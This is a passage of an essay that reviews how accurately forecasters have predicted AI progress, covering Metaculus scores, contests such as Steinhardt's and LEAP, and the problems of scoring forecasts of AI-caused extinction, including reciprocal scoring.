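The tilt towards "yes" also appears in Dillon's wider data. On both PredictionBook and Metaculus, events happened less often than people predicted, and the gap was larger for longer-range forecasts. On PredictionBook questions more than five years ahead, the best straight-line correction would have lowered a 50% forecast to 32%, though Dillon did not trust the exact numbers. This pattern is a poor guide to AI, where top forecasters have since erred in the other direction, though taken alone it would be a reason to lower long-range forecasts of dramatic events.

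### Is 0.207 close to chance?

In early 2023, critics noticed that Metaculus's score for the category "artificial intelligence" was 0.237, compared with 0.126 for all questions, and called the AI score close to random. Metaculus replied that May in *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* (2023), pointing out that AI questions were spread over several categories. Across those categories, the community prediction scored 0.207 on 64 resolved yes/no AI questions, which had drawn 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 people.

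How good a score of 0.207 looks depends on how it is interpreted. One way is to find the constant error that would give the same score. *Metaculus' predictions are much better than low-information priors* does this for a nearly identical score, 0.210, and finds that a forecaster would get it by giving 54% to everything that happens and 46% to everything that doesn't. Interpreted this way, the forecasts seem almost worthless.

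But a forecaster who always leaned the right way by only four points would be very unusual, since they would pick the right side every time yet have far too little confidence. A calibrated forecaster who is right 71% of the time also scores about 0.207. The community's score of 0.127 on all questions matches that of a calibrated forecaster who is right 85% of the time. This comparison is fairer, and the gap between 71% and 85% is still large.

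Metaculus also simulated outcomes on the assumption that the community's probabilities were exactly right, and the score was worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations. The company reasoned that since the forecasts might be perfectly calibrated, nobody could conclude that they were near chance. This does not follow, because a crowd that answered 50% to every question could also be perfectly calibrated.

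With 64 independent questions and forecasts about as confident as these, luck would typically move the average score by roughly 0.02. The score of 0.207 is better than always saying 50% by about twice that amount, and worse than the community's average on all topics by three to four times that amount. So the community probably knew something about AI, but it clearly did worse there than elsewhere. Both conclusions are weaker if the outcomes were correlated.

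Metaculus had better results on 88 questions that asked for a number or a date. It scored these by averaging the Brier score over every possible yes/no version of the question, such as whether the answer would be below 10, below 20 and so on. The community scored 0.096, while spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range would have scored 0.172. Luck is very unlikely to explain this difference, but an even spread is easy to beat. The question's writer sets the range, and if it is wide, anyone with a rough idea of the answer can do better than an even spread.

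### The AI Progress Tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned an AI forecasting tournament from Metaculus, with prize money for accuracy. The tournament had 111 questions with horizons from six months to more than six years, and 69 of them had resolved clearly by June 2023. The questions covered performance on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems), computing hardware, numbers of research papers and economic measures.

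Forecasters drew a probability curve over a range of possible values. The log score on such questions is the base-2 logarithm of the curve's height at the true value divided by the height of a flat line. A flat line therefore scores zero, and higher scores are better, unlike with the Brier score. The tournament's average was 0.701, meaning the curve was typically about 1.6 times as high as the flat line. The average for all numerical questions on Metaculus was 2.17, or about 4.5 times as high. Metaculus limits the curve to roughly 35 times the height of the flat line, so the maximum score is about 5.1.

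This comparison makes the tournament look somewhat worse than it was. The scores are for the forecasts as they stood when each question closed, and many of the AI questions closed more than a year before the answer was known, which is unusual on Metaculus. About 70% of the forecasts beat the flat line, which is better than it may sound. Even a perfect forecast for the sum of two dice would beat it only two thirds of the time, because the less likely totals sometimes come up.

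Across all the questions, the forecasts were neither too high nor too low overall, but forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated progress in computing hardware and the number of papers. Shortages after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners explain some of the hardware errors. No similar temporary cause explains the benchmark errors. These matter most for beliefs about AI risk, and a forecaster reassured by the overall lack of bias would have missed them.

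### Harder questions, smaller crowds or less skill?

Small crowds do not explain the weak record. In March 2023, questions in Metaculus's "artificial intelligence" category had an average of 105 forecasters, compared with 88 for all questions. In the tournament, questions with 100 forecasters did no better than questions with 25. Once a few dozen people have answered, adding more does little to cancel individual errors and cannot remove shared ones. *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?* distinguishes whether larger crowds are associated with better forecasts from whether they cause them.

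The difficulty of the questions is harder to judge. *Metaculus' predictions are much better than low-information priors* tested a simple rule that forecasts each question from how often earlier questions in the same categories resolved "yes". The table compares the rule's scores with those of the community prediction and the "Metaculus Prediction", a second combined forecast that gave more weight to people with good track records and moved the result further from 50%.

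| Method | AI questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| Past frequency of "yes" | 0.248 | 0.247 |
| Community prediction | 0.210 | 0.127 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.160 | 0.122 |

Past frequencies were equally useless for both sets of questions, so the AI questions were not harder in that respect. But the community improved on the simple rule by only 15% for AI questions, compared with 49% for all questions. Forecasters may have had less information about AI, since laboratories keep their plans secret and there are no opinion polls for research breakthroughs.

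But the bottom row suggests that the same members' forecasts on AI questions could have been more accurate if combined differently. Its method cuts the gap between AI and other topics from 0.083 to 0.038, though it makes almost no difference across all questions. If AI questions had simply been unpredictable, changing how the forecasts were combined should not have helped so much. The company's own study gave the Metaculus Prediction a worse score on AI questions, 0.182, which would reduce the gap by less.

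The community prediction was least accurate long before questions resolved. On the 21 questions in the "artificial intelligence" category that were open six months before they resolved, it scored 0.240 at that point. On the 13 that were open a year before, it scored 0.254, slightly worse than saying 50% every time. Across all topics, it scored 0.127 at six months and 0.145 at a year. The tournament, by contrast, showed no clear decline in accuracy between questions less than a year ahead and questions about two years ahead, and 13 questions are too few to settle whether accuracy falls further ahead of the outcome.

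These scores date from when ChatGPT was about six months old, and Metaculus has since grown to 22,000 questions and 3.2 million predictions on all topics, according to its *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*. Its much-quoted forecast for the arrival of general AI has moved by years without resolving, so its accuracy can't yet be scored. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* summarises a newer result from outside Metaculus, a forecasting group's survey about 2025. The median forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on the growth of AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. This suggests that the old error on benchmarks is not permanent, though one year is a small sample.

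Skilled forecasters also still seem able to do better than the ordinary crowd. *AI forecasting in 2026* puts Metaculus's professional forecasters ahead of its AI programs, which come close to the community prediction.

The Metaculus Prediction's success on AI questions is some of the better evidence that general forecasting skill carries over to AI. Most members earned their track records on other topics, and giving more weight to members with the best records seems to have helped. But the method also pushed forecasts away from 50%, and the published scores do not separate the effect of this from the effect of the weighting. Metaculus could test whether skill carries over by ranking members on their other forecasts and then comparing their scores on AI questions.

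## Contests on AI progress since 2021: did feedback correct the errors?

Several groups have forecast AI progress, found out how wrong they were and forecast again. If they learned from the feedback, their later errors should be smaller and should no longer be mostly in the same direction.

### Steinhardt's contest, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who runs a machine-learning group at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Entrants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

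| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy (images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. If the questions were independent and the ranges well calibrated, two or more misses out of four would happen about 5% of the time. On MATH, AI had almost reached the 52% that the forecasters expected for 2025.

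Timing made the forecasters' error on the MATH benchmark look larger. Google published Minerva, which raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%, on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted. If Google had published it a day later, the official result would have been about 7% and the forecast slightly too high. But the forecasters expected only 21% by June 2023, so they would still have been badly wrong a year later.

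Hypermind's prizes were small, about $20 per person per question, and its website limited how wide a range people could enter. Neither problem affected Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong track records whom Steinhardt paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast. They gave only about a 25% chance that the MATH record would be above 50% in 2026.

The contest's ranking did not show how badly forecasters had done as a group. Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, came 70th out of 146, slightly above average, despite missing badly on two questions. According to his *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022*, the crowd also missed badly on both.

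*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared the next round of forecasts, made in the summer of 2022, with the results for June 2023, which were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt made his own forecasts this time, and both results fell near the middle of his ranges. Metaculus's community prediction from the same day was similar and slightly better.

Hypermind's forecasters had another month of information but corrected only one of their two errors. The MATH result was within their range, but the MMLU result was again far above it. In July 2022 Steinhardt had publicly called their MMLU median of 72.5% too low, because combining two published methods should already give about 74%. Some forecasters may not have updated their old forecasts, as one commenter suggested. Another commenter, who took part in the contest, skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's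 score for months before the model's release.

The clearest improvement was Steinhardt's own. In 2021 he found Hypermind's forecast of 52% on MATH by 2025 surprisingly high. A year later he wrote down where further gains might come from, such as better prompts and larger models, and how much each might add. When the results came in, he could see from this list, as he could not have from a Brier score alone, that he had identified most of the sources but forgotten that larger models usually train on more data.

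Steinhardt also thinks practice in calibration helped him. His median forecast for MATH in 2024 was almost the same as the XPT AI experts' median, but he gave a very high score a greater probability than they did. But this is his own explanation, and only two of his forecasts had resolved. He ranked the XPT's experts above its superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* confirms that both groups underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and the Mathematical Olympiad.

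What forecasters learn about one benchmark soon goes out of date. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that AI systems often get close to full marks on leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release. By 2025 forecasters were predicting scores on a new set of benchmarks.

### The 2025 survey

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, invited its readers and followers to make forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, analysed the answers of the 421 participants. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes like human extinction.

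The combined forecast was the median of everyone's median.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Combined forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
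| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

Epoch AI judged the benchmark forecasts mostly right. That was a little generous, because Epoch AI later corrected the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast error on that benchmark. On Cybench, many forecasters thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that suggested cyberattack capability. Others called the test hard without looking at how fast scores were already rising.

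The almost perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the record jumped from 2% to about 25%. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30% too low, and those made afterwards were about 10% too high. Metaculus's forecasters overestimated by more than the later survey group. Early in 2025, their median for *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 65.7%, though it came from only 15 forecasts.

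The announcement also affected individual rankings. According to the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo, another author of AI 2027, came 41st overall but 8th among the 138 people who had answered before the announcement.

Forecasters could add a range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. Across all seven questions, about 77% of the 906 usable ranges contained it, though for revenue only 58% did. The overall rate is far better than Metaculus's early record on numerical AI questions, but fewer than half of the respondents gave ranges, and those who did were probably more careful than the rest.

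The starting figure explains part of the revenue error. The survey gave $4.7 billion, which included an old number for OpenAI, but the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The combined forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times. The same growth from the correct figure would have given about $22 billion, closing roughly two fifths of the gap between the forecast and actual revenue. The rest of the gap arose because revenue grew faster than forecast, by nearly five times in a single year.

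The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The combined forecast gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but they were the closest in the survey to questions about catastrophe.

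The same organisers ran a new survey in January 2026, again asking about benchmarks, revenue and public opinion. Participants could first read how the 2025 forecasts had turned out, so once 2026 is over, their answers will be a useful test of whether they learned from those results.

### LEAP's forecasts and what happened

LEAP covers a wider range of opinion. Its panel has 339 experts (119 in policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists), along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. About once a month, they answer five or six questions and explain their reasoning. For a quantity such as a benchmark score, they estimate the median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. They receive a fixed payment and can win prizes for accuracy, which is measured with proper scoring rules.

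People who agree to join such a panel may differ from those who decline. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI, made up 14% of the experts invited but 28% of those who answered. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that reducing their weight to 14% did not meaningfully change the results.

The table shows median expert forecasts, except for revenue, where the forecast is the superforecasters'.

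| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
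| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | OpenAI's AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, with a computer-checked proof |

The programming result looks more dramatic than it was. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* compares the forecast with the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A reader pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems. When LEAP asked the question, the best models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. Taking the best score of many models on so few problems also favours lucky models. Even so, the experts' median forecast was about two problems for 2026 and five for 2030.

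METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks by the time a human expert would need to do them. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it can complete four times out of five. The record was 1.5 hours when LEAP's survey opened on 20 April 2026. Before it closed three weeks later, METR had published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The public had predicted 3 hours for the end of the year, and superforecasters had predicted 3.5.

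This question is the best test so far of whether LEAP's panellists learned from their errors. Their earliest questions did not resolve until the end of 2025, after the programming survey had closed. By April 2026 they had had a chance to see that AI was progressing faster than they had forecast, yet the level they predicted for December was roughly what AI achieved in May.

The Millennium Prize question shows how a forecast can score well even if it misses the development that matters. LEAP asked it in August and September 2025, with deadlines of 2027, 2030 and 2040 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). A problem counts as solved only once the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts the solution, and its rules require it to wait at least two years after publication. The answer for 2027 will therefore be "no", even though OpenAI published the computer-checked proof in September 2026.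 Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he gave 2% for 2027 because he had read this rule. He will deserve his excellent score, but it won't measure his ability to foresee what AI can do.

LEAP's question on AI use at work had a different problem, a baseline that was later revised. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and that the actual figure was 5.7%. LEAP had given them a baseline of 2% for late 2024, which the researchers who produced it revised to about 4%. So the panellists had predicted a doubling, and the actual increase from the revised baseline was smaller.

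### Who was least wrong?

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and is a member of the panel, compared several groups over 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic.

LEAP's data support part of this ranking. The public expected AI to score 50% on FrontierMath by 2030, while experts expected 75%. Where experts and superforecasters disagreed, the experts usually expected more progress. But the gap between experts and superforecasters was small, and by the spring 2026 survey it had reversed on several questions. For example, superforecasters expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030.

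The judgment about company leaders is harder to check. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything. Nobody set criteria for settling this prediction, so how far off he was depends on how the reader interprets "broadly".

The AI Futures Project's AI 2027, published in 2025, contains more precise predictions, most of which overestimated the speed of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that progress on quantities such as benchmark scores had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. With more data, they raised this to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. In it, the largest AI company was earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual rate was about $65 billion.

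Todd's formal forecasts were higher than most, but he expected only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a score that AI passed in 2025. He also gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or a similar problem by the end of 2027. He cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in which the median date for AI to solve such a problem was about 2054.

### Why the forecasts were too slow

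One reason Todd gives for his errors is that progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. For example, if something used to double every year but has lately doubled every six months, in a year it will be twice as large on the old trend and four times as large on the new one, and a forecaster who splits the difference will predict three times. That is reasonable if both trends are equally likely, but if the faster one continues, every forecast made this way will be too low.

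Taking a middle position is harder to defend after another year of fast progress. LEAP's experts expected METR's time horizon to rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December 2026, which means doubling about every seven months. Todd says he had corrected his mistake by the end of 2025. His forecast of 6 hours implies doubling about every four months, and in October it seemed on track.

His other mistake was misreading percentages. A rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark roughly doubles the odds, meaning the number of problems solved for every one left unsolved. So do rises from 10% to 20% and from 50% to 67%, though they look much larger. If the odds double at a steady rate, the score rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near 100%. Forecasters who see only the slow start will therefore underestimate later progress.

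But people who know about this curve can rely on it too much. Some forecasters in the 2025 survey argued that SWE-bench Verified had reached the steep part and would soon be near 90%, but it ended the year at 81%.

Reliance on past frequencies is another possible explanation, as Mayland's account of the Millennium Prize question illustrates. He estimated that the seven problems had been around for about 100 years on average, and mathematicians had solved one, a rate of one solution in 700 problem-years. The six remaining problems would add 30 problem-years by 2030, which gives about a 4% chance that anyone solves one, with or without AI. Mayland ended at 40%, mainly because the head of Google DeepMind had said that his company might be a year and a half from a solution. The panel's median of about 20% was also well above the past frequency, so these forecasters did not rely on the method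 alone, though it may have kept many of their forecasts low.

The habit also doesn't explain why people who reasoned from trends made forecasts that were too slow. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need and when developers could afford it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that most of her assumptions held up, but her central date, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. That judgment is based on current expectations, since the forecast has not resolved. Cotra, who has since shortened her timelines, came third in the 2025 survey.

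Some of the error probably came from an acceleration that forecasters could not have predicted from the existing data. The FrontierMath record was 19% when LEAP first asked about it in the summer of 2025, 41% at the end of the year and 94% by September 2026. The odds implied by these scores doubled about every four months in the second half of 2025 and about every two months after that. Even a forecaster who had correctly extended the 2025 trend would have expected roughly 77% by September 2026.

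Forecasters who looked beyond the record score could have seen hints of what was coming, however. In October 2025 the best single run on FrontierMath had solved 29% of the problems, but Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* found that 57% had been solved at least once by some model.

### Does faster progress mean more risk?

If forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, they may also have underestimated the chance that it causes a catastrophe, because faster progress leaves less time to learn how to control AI systems and prepare for their misuse. LEAP's experts seem to agree, since they thought an AI-related global catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely with rapid progress to 2030 as with slow progress. Some of the contests' errors were about safety. The 2025 forecasters underestimated how soon AI would help people make biological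 weapons. In Steinhardt's contest, the only first-year result below the forecast was for resistance to deception, although the test used altered pictures, so it is a narrow measure of safety.

How much a risk estimate should rise depends on the period it covers. LEAP's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning affordable AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work. If all the risk came from such systems, and they were equally dangerous whenever they arrived, becoming certain that they would arrive before 2100 would raise the estimate for that period by only a quarter. The same experts' answers imply roughly a 20% chance of arrival by 2039, so becoming certain of arrival by then could raise the estimate for that shorter period up to fivefold. Someone who thinks that faster progress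 is itself dangerous should make a larger correction for 2100 too.

The opposite argument is that some of the evidence should lower estimates of the risk. AI has become far more capable than most forecasters expected, but its effects on employment and economic output are still small, as Todd and most of the others predicted. Someone who thought in 2022 that systems as capable as today's would probably cause a catastrophe should now think such systems less dangerous, and this could offset some or all of the increase in their risk estimate from faster progress. The argument has little force against people who expect the danger to come from much more capable systems, because they would not have predicted a catastrophe yet.

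The 2025 survey allows a limited check on whether one side of the debate about AI forecasts its progress more accurately. Its respondents were more worried than most people, and their benchmark forecasts were fairly good. But within the survey, people who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted the benchmarks slightly better than those who expected it sooner, by a margin that could easily be chance. A year of benchmark results could not settle the disagreement between these groups, because some people expect rapid gains on benchmarks but doubt that these will soon lead to machines that can replace human workers.

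## Scoring a forecast of extinction: a worked example

Suppose Ruth gives a 0.4% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and Sam gives 3%. These are close to the 2022 XPT medians, which Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report as 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. Sam's estimate is more than seven times Ruth's, a large enough difference to change what a government should spend on preventing extinction. But if people are still here in 2100, that will be almost no help in deciding which of the two was right.

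### What survival would reveal

The table shows their scores, with the Brier score on the 0-to-1 scale.

| | Ruth (0.4%) | Sam (3%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if there is no extinction | 0.000016 | 0.0009 |
| Brier score if there is extinction | 0.992 | 0.941 |
| Log score if there is no extinction | −0.004 | −0.030 |
| Log score if there is extinction | −5.52 | −3.51 |

If humanity survives, Ruth's Brier score is better by less than 0.001. In the Good Judgment Project, an hour of training improved the average score by about 0.02 on this scale, more than twenty times as much.

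A more direct measure is how far the outcome should shift someone's trust between the two, which depends on the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. Ruth gave survival 99.6% and Sam gave it 97%, so survival favours Ruth by a factor of 99.6/97, or about 1.03. Someone who initially thought them equally likely to be right would become 50.7% confident in Ruth. Extinction would favour Sam by a factor of 3/0.4, or 7.5.

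If Ruth said 0.4% and Sam said 3% on many independent questions, these factors would multiply, and it is easier to add their natural logarithms. Each "no" adds 0.0265 to the case for Ruth and each "yes" adds 2.015 to the case for Sam, so one "yes" cancels about 76 "no"s. Evidence of 20 to 1, a fairly ordinary standard of proof, requires a total of ln 20, or 2.996.

If Sam is right, 3% of the answers will be "yes", and the average question will add to the case for him

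0.03 × 2.015 − 0.97 × 0.0265 = 0.0348

Dividing 2.996 by 0.0348 gives about 86 questions. If Ruth is right, the average question will add to the case for her

0.996 × 0.0265 − 0.004 × 2.015 = 0.0183

which gives about 164 questions. Even these numbers are only averages. If Sam is right, there is still a 7% chance that all 86 answers are "no", in which case the evidence will favour Ruth by almost 10 to 1.

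There is only one extinction question to score, and splitting it into yearly questions would not provide more evidence about whose forecast is better. A platform could ask every year whether AI will cause extinction in the next twelve months, which would make 74 questions by 2100. But Ruth already gives a 99.6% chance of surviving all 74 years and Sam gives 97%, so 74 years of survival would favour Ruth by the same factor of 1.03 as the single question.

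Seismologists also forecast rare events, but they have far more of them to score. In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) consider events with a true probability of about 0.1%, similar to the estimated chance of a strong earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck. Forecasters divide a map into cells a tenth of a degree wide and treat each cell as a separate yes/no question. Even with so many questions, Serafini and colleagues recommend checking whether there is enough data to prefer one forecaster to another.

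Survival would be stronger evidence against much higher forecasts. It would favor Ruth's forecast 2 to 1 over a forecast of 50%, and 20 to 1 over a forecast of 95%. So survival could discredit a forecast of near-certain extinction, but it couldn't settle a disagreement between people who both think extinction unlikely.

### Which errors a score punishes

As Serafini and colleagues point out, a forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true probability. If the true chance of extinction were 1%, someone who called it impossible would have a better expected score than Sam. That forecast would never have a better expected log score, because the log score's penalty for a wrong forecast of zero is unlimited.

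Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, therefore recommend log scores for such questions. They also describe a dispute about whether to go further and punish underestimates more than overestimates, since complacency about extinction could do far more harm than a false alarm. They oppose this because it would reward people for reporting higher probabilities than they believe. They would ask forecasters for their honest probabilities and let policymakers decide how much caution a given probability justifies.

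### Further obstacles

If AI does cause extinction, Sam will deserve the better score, but nobody will be left to give it to him. Nobody can ever see Ruth's low forecast lose. (The XPT counted a fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction, so a few thousand survivors could in principle settle its question, though they would probably have other priorities.)

This also means the Brier score no longer rewards honesty. Suppose Sam believes the chance of extinction is 3% but knows that he will be scored only if people survive. If he reports q, his expected penalty is 0.97 × q², which is smallest when q is zero, so his best strategy is to say that extinction is impossible. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) describes the opposite distortion. When the public judges forecasters only on disasters that happened, those who exaggerate the danger look best.

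Money paid in 2100 wouldn't motivate anyone much either. A tournament could promise each forecaster $1,000 in that year, minus $1,000 times the Brier score. If people survived, Ruth would receive 88 cents more than Sam, which at 5% interest is worth about 2 cents today. Reputation is a weak incentive for the same reason. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock expect people to feel less accountable when feedback is decades away. They cite earlier work by Tetlock in which delayed feedback led experts, especially those attached to one big theory, to make bolder forecasts.

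Forecasts can also change the outcome. Sam's 3% might be correct when he gives it, but alarm governments enough that they reduce the risk to 0.4%. Survival would then count slightly in Ruth's favour, even though Sam's forecast was correct and helped reduce the risk. Forecasters must therefore decide how much of a response to expect. Ruth may be just as worried as Sam about uncontrolled AI but more confident that governments will step in.

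The XPT's question, whether AI would "cause" extinction, is also ambiguous. If an AI system misreads a radar signal and starts a nuclear war, or a terrorist uses a chatbot to design a virus, reasonable people could disagree about whether AI was the cause. Two forecasters might agree on the chance of every such event and still give different answers. The population threshold also excludes some disasters that count as existential, such as billions of people living permanently under the control of machines.

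### Reciprocal scoring

Forecasters could try to avoid the problem of precautions by giving two probabilities, one if a policy is adopted and one if it isn't. But the difference between them can mislead, as *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains. Someone who thinks masks work might still expect more Covid deaths in a country that requires them, because governments are more likely to require masks when an epidemic is bad. Forecasts about AI could mislead in the same way if strict laws come only after a frightening accident.

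They would instead ask what would happen if a government adopted the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. This is a clearer question, but it describes a world that nobody will observe, so the answer can never be scored against reality. They therefore score forecasters against one another:

1. Researchers recruit people with strong forecasting records who care about being accurate.
2. They divide these people into two teams that cannot communicate.
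3. Members of each team study the question together, and each one predicts the median forecast of the other team.
4. Once both teams have answered, the researchers pay larger prizes to people whose forecasts were closer to the other team's median.

The process can be finished in days, even for a question about 2100. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that it might work because, if all the forecasters expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them to agree on.

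But they could also agree on a different answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They win a prize only if they all give the same answer. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize. Suppose Anna always does the careful work, and Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group does. If they also believe that careful work leads everyone to the same number, and the prize is worth the effort, they should do the work too.

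Forecasters might still misreport their beliefs. Someone who thinks the other team is too optimistic has a reason to sound optimistic too, and someone with rare information has a reason to ignore it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams so that rare information is more likely to reach both sides. If each of the 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Anonymity makes it harder for friends on different teams to collude, and requiring forecasters to contribute to their team's discussion discourages laziness.

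These precautions do not address errors that everyone shares. In the formal version of the argument, each forecaster receives an imperfect signal about the truth, and the signals are right on average. If every signal were instead too low by the same amount, the teams would agree just as closely and win the same prizes.

### The evidence for reciprocal scoring

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 members of the public to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including the oil price, Covid cases in New York and the temperature in Sydney. They randomly assigned people to different rules for winning a $100 prize. A separate group of 17 superforecasters answered the same questions. The table shows errors in standard deviations relative to the lottery group's average, so lower numbers are better.

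| How people could win the prize | People | Median error, best guess | Median error, full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| By lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| By being close to the outcome | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| By being close to the superforecasters' answers | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters, by being close to the outcome | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring on people's best guesses. When the researchers also counted the ranges people gave, it did slightly worse, but still better than the lottery.

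This is good evidence that people will work to predict an expert panel, but weaker support for the full method. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that the superforecasters in the experiment were predicting the outcome, not the other group's answers. They knew they would be scored against the outcome within weeks, so their answers gave everyone else a target tied to reality. Two teams predicting each other's estimates of extinction would not have such a target.

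A second study was closer to the full method. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of Covid, and how many deaths each of 13 policies or combinations of policies would prevent. The teams ranked the policies similarly for 2020, with a correlation of 0.83. The correlation was only 0.60 for the low end of their ranges and 0.74 for the high end, so they agreed less about unlikely outcomes, the kind that matter for extinction.

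Nobody could check the policy estimates directly, because no government ran the experiments. But the teams also forecast the actual number of deaths, and their combined median was far too low two years in a row. It was 280,000 for 2020, when almost 379,000 people died, and about 110,000 for 2021, when nearly 317,000 had died by late September. The method did not prevent these errors, and Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock later wrote that agreement between teams "is no guarantee of truth".

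Most of the forecasters seem to have been honest. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 said they had always reported their true beliefs. The other seven said that when they had not, their forecasts differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average.

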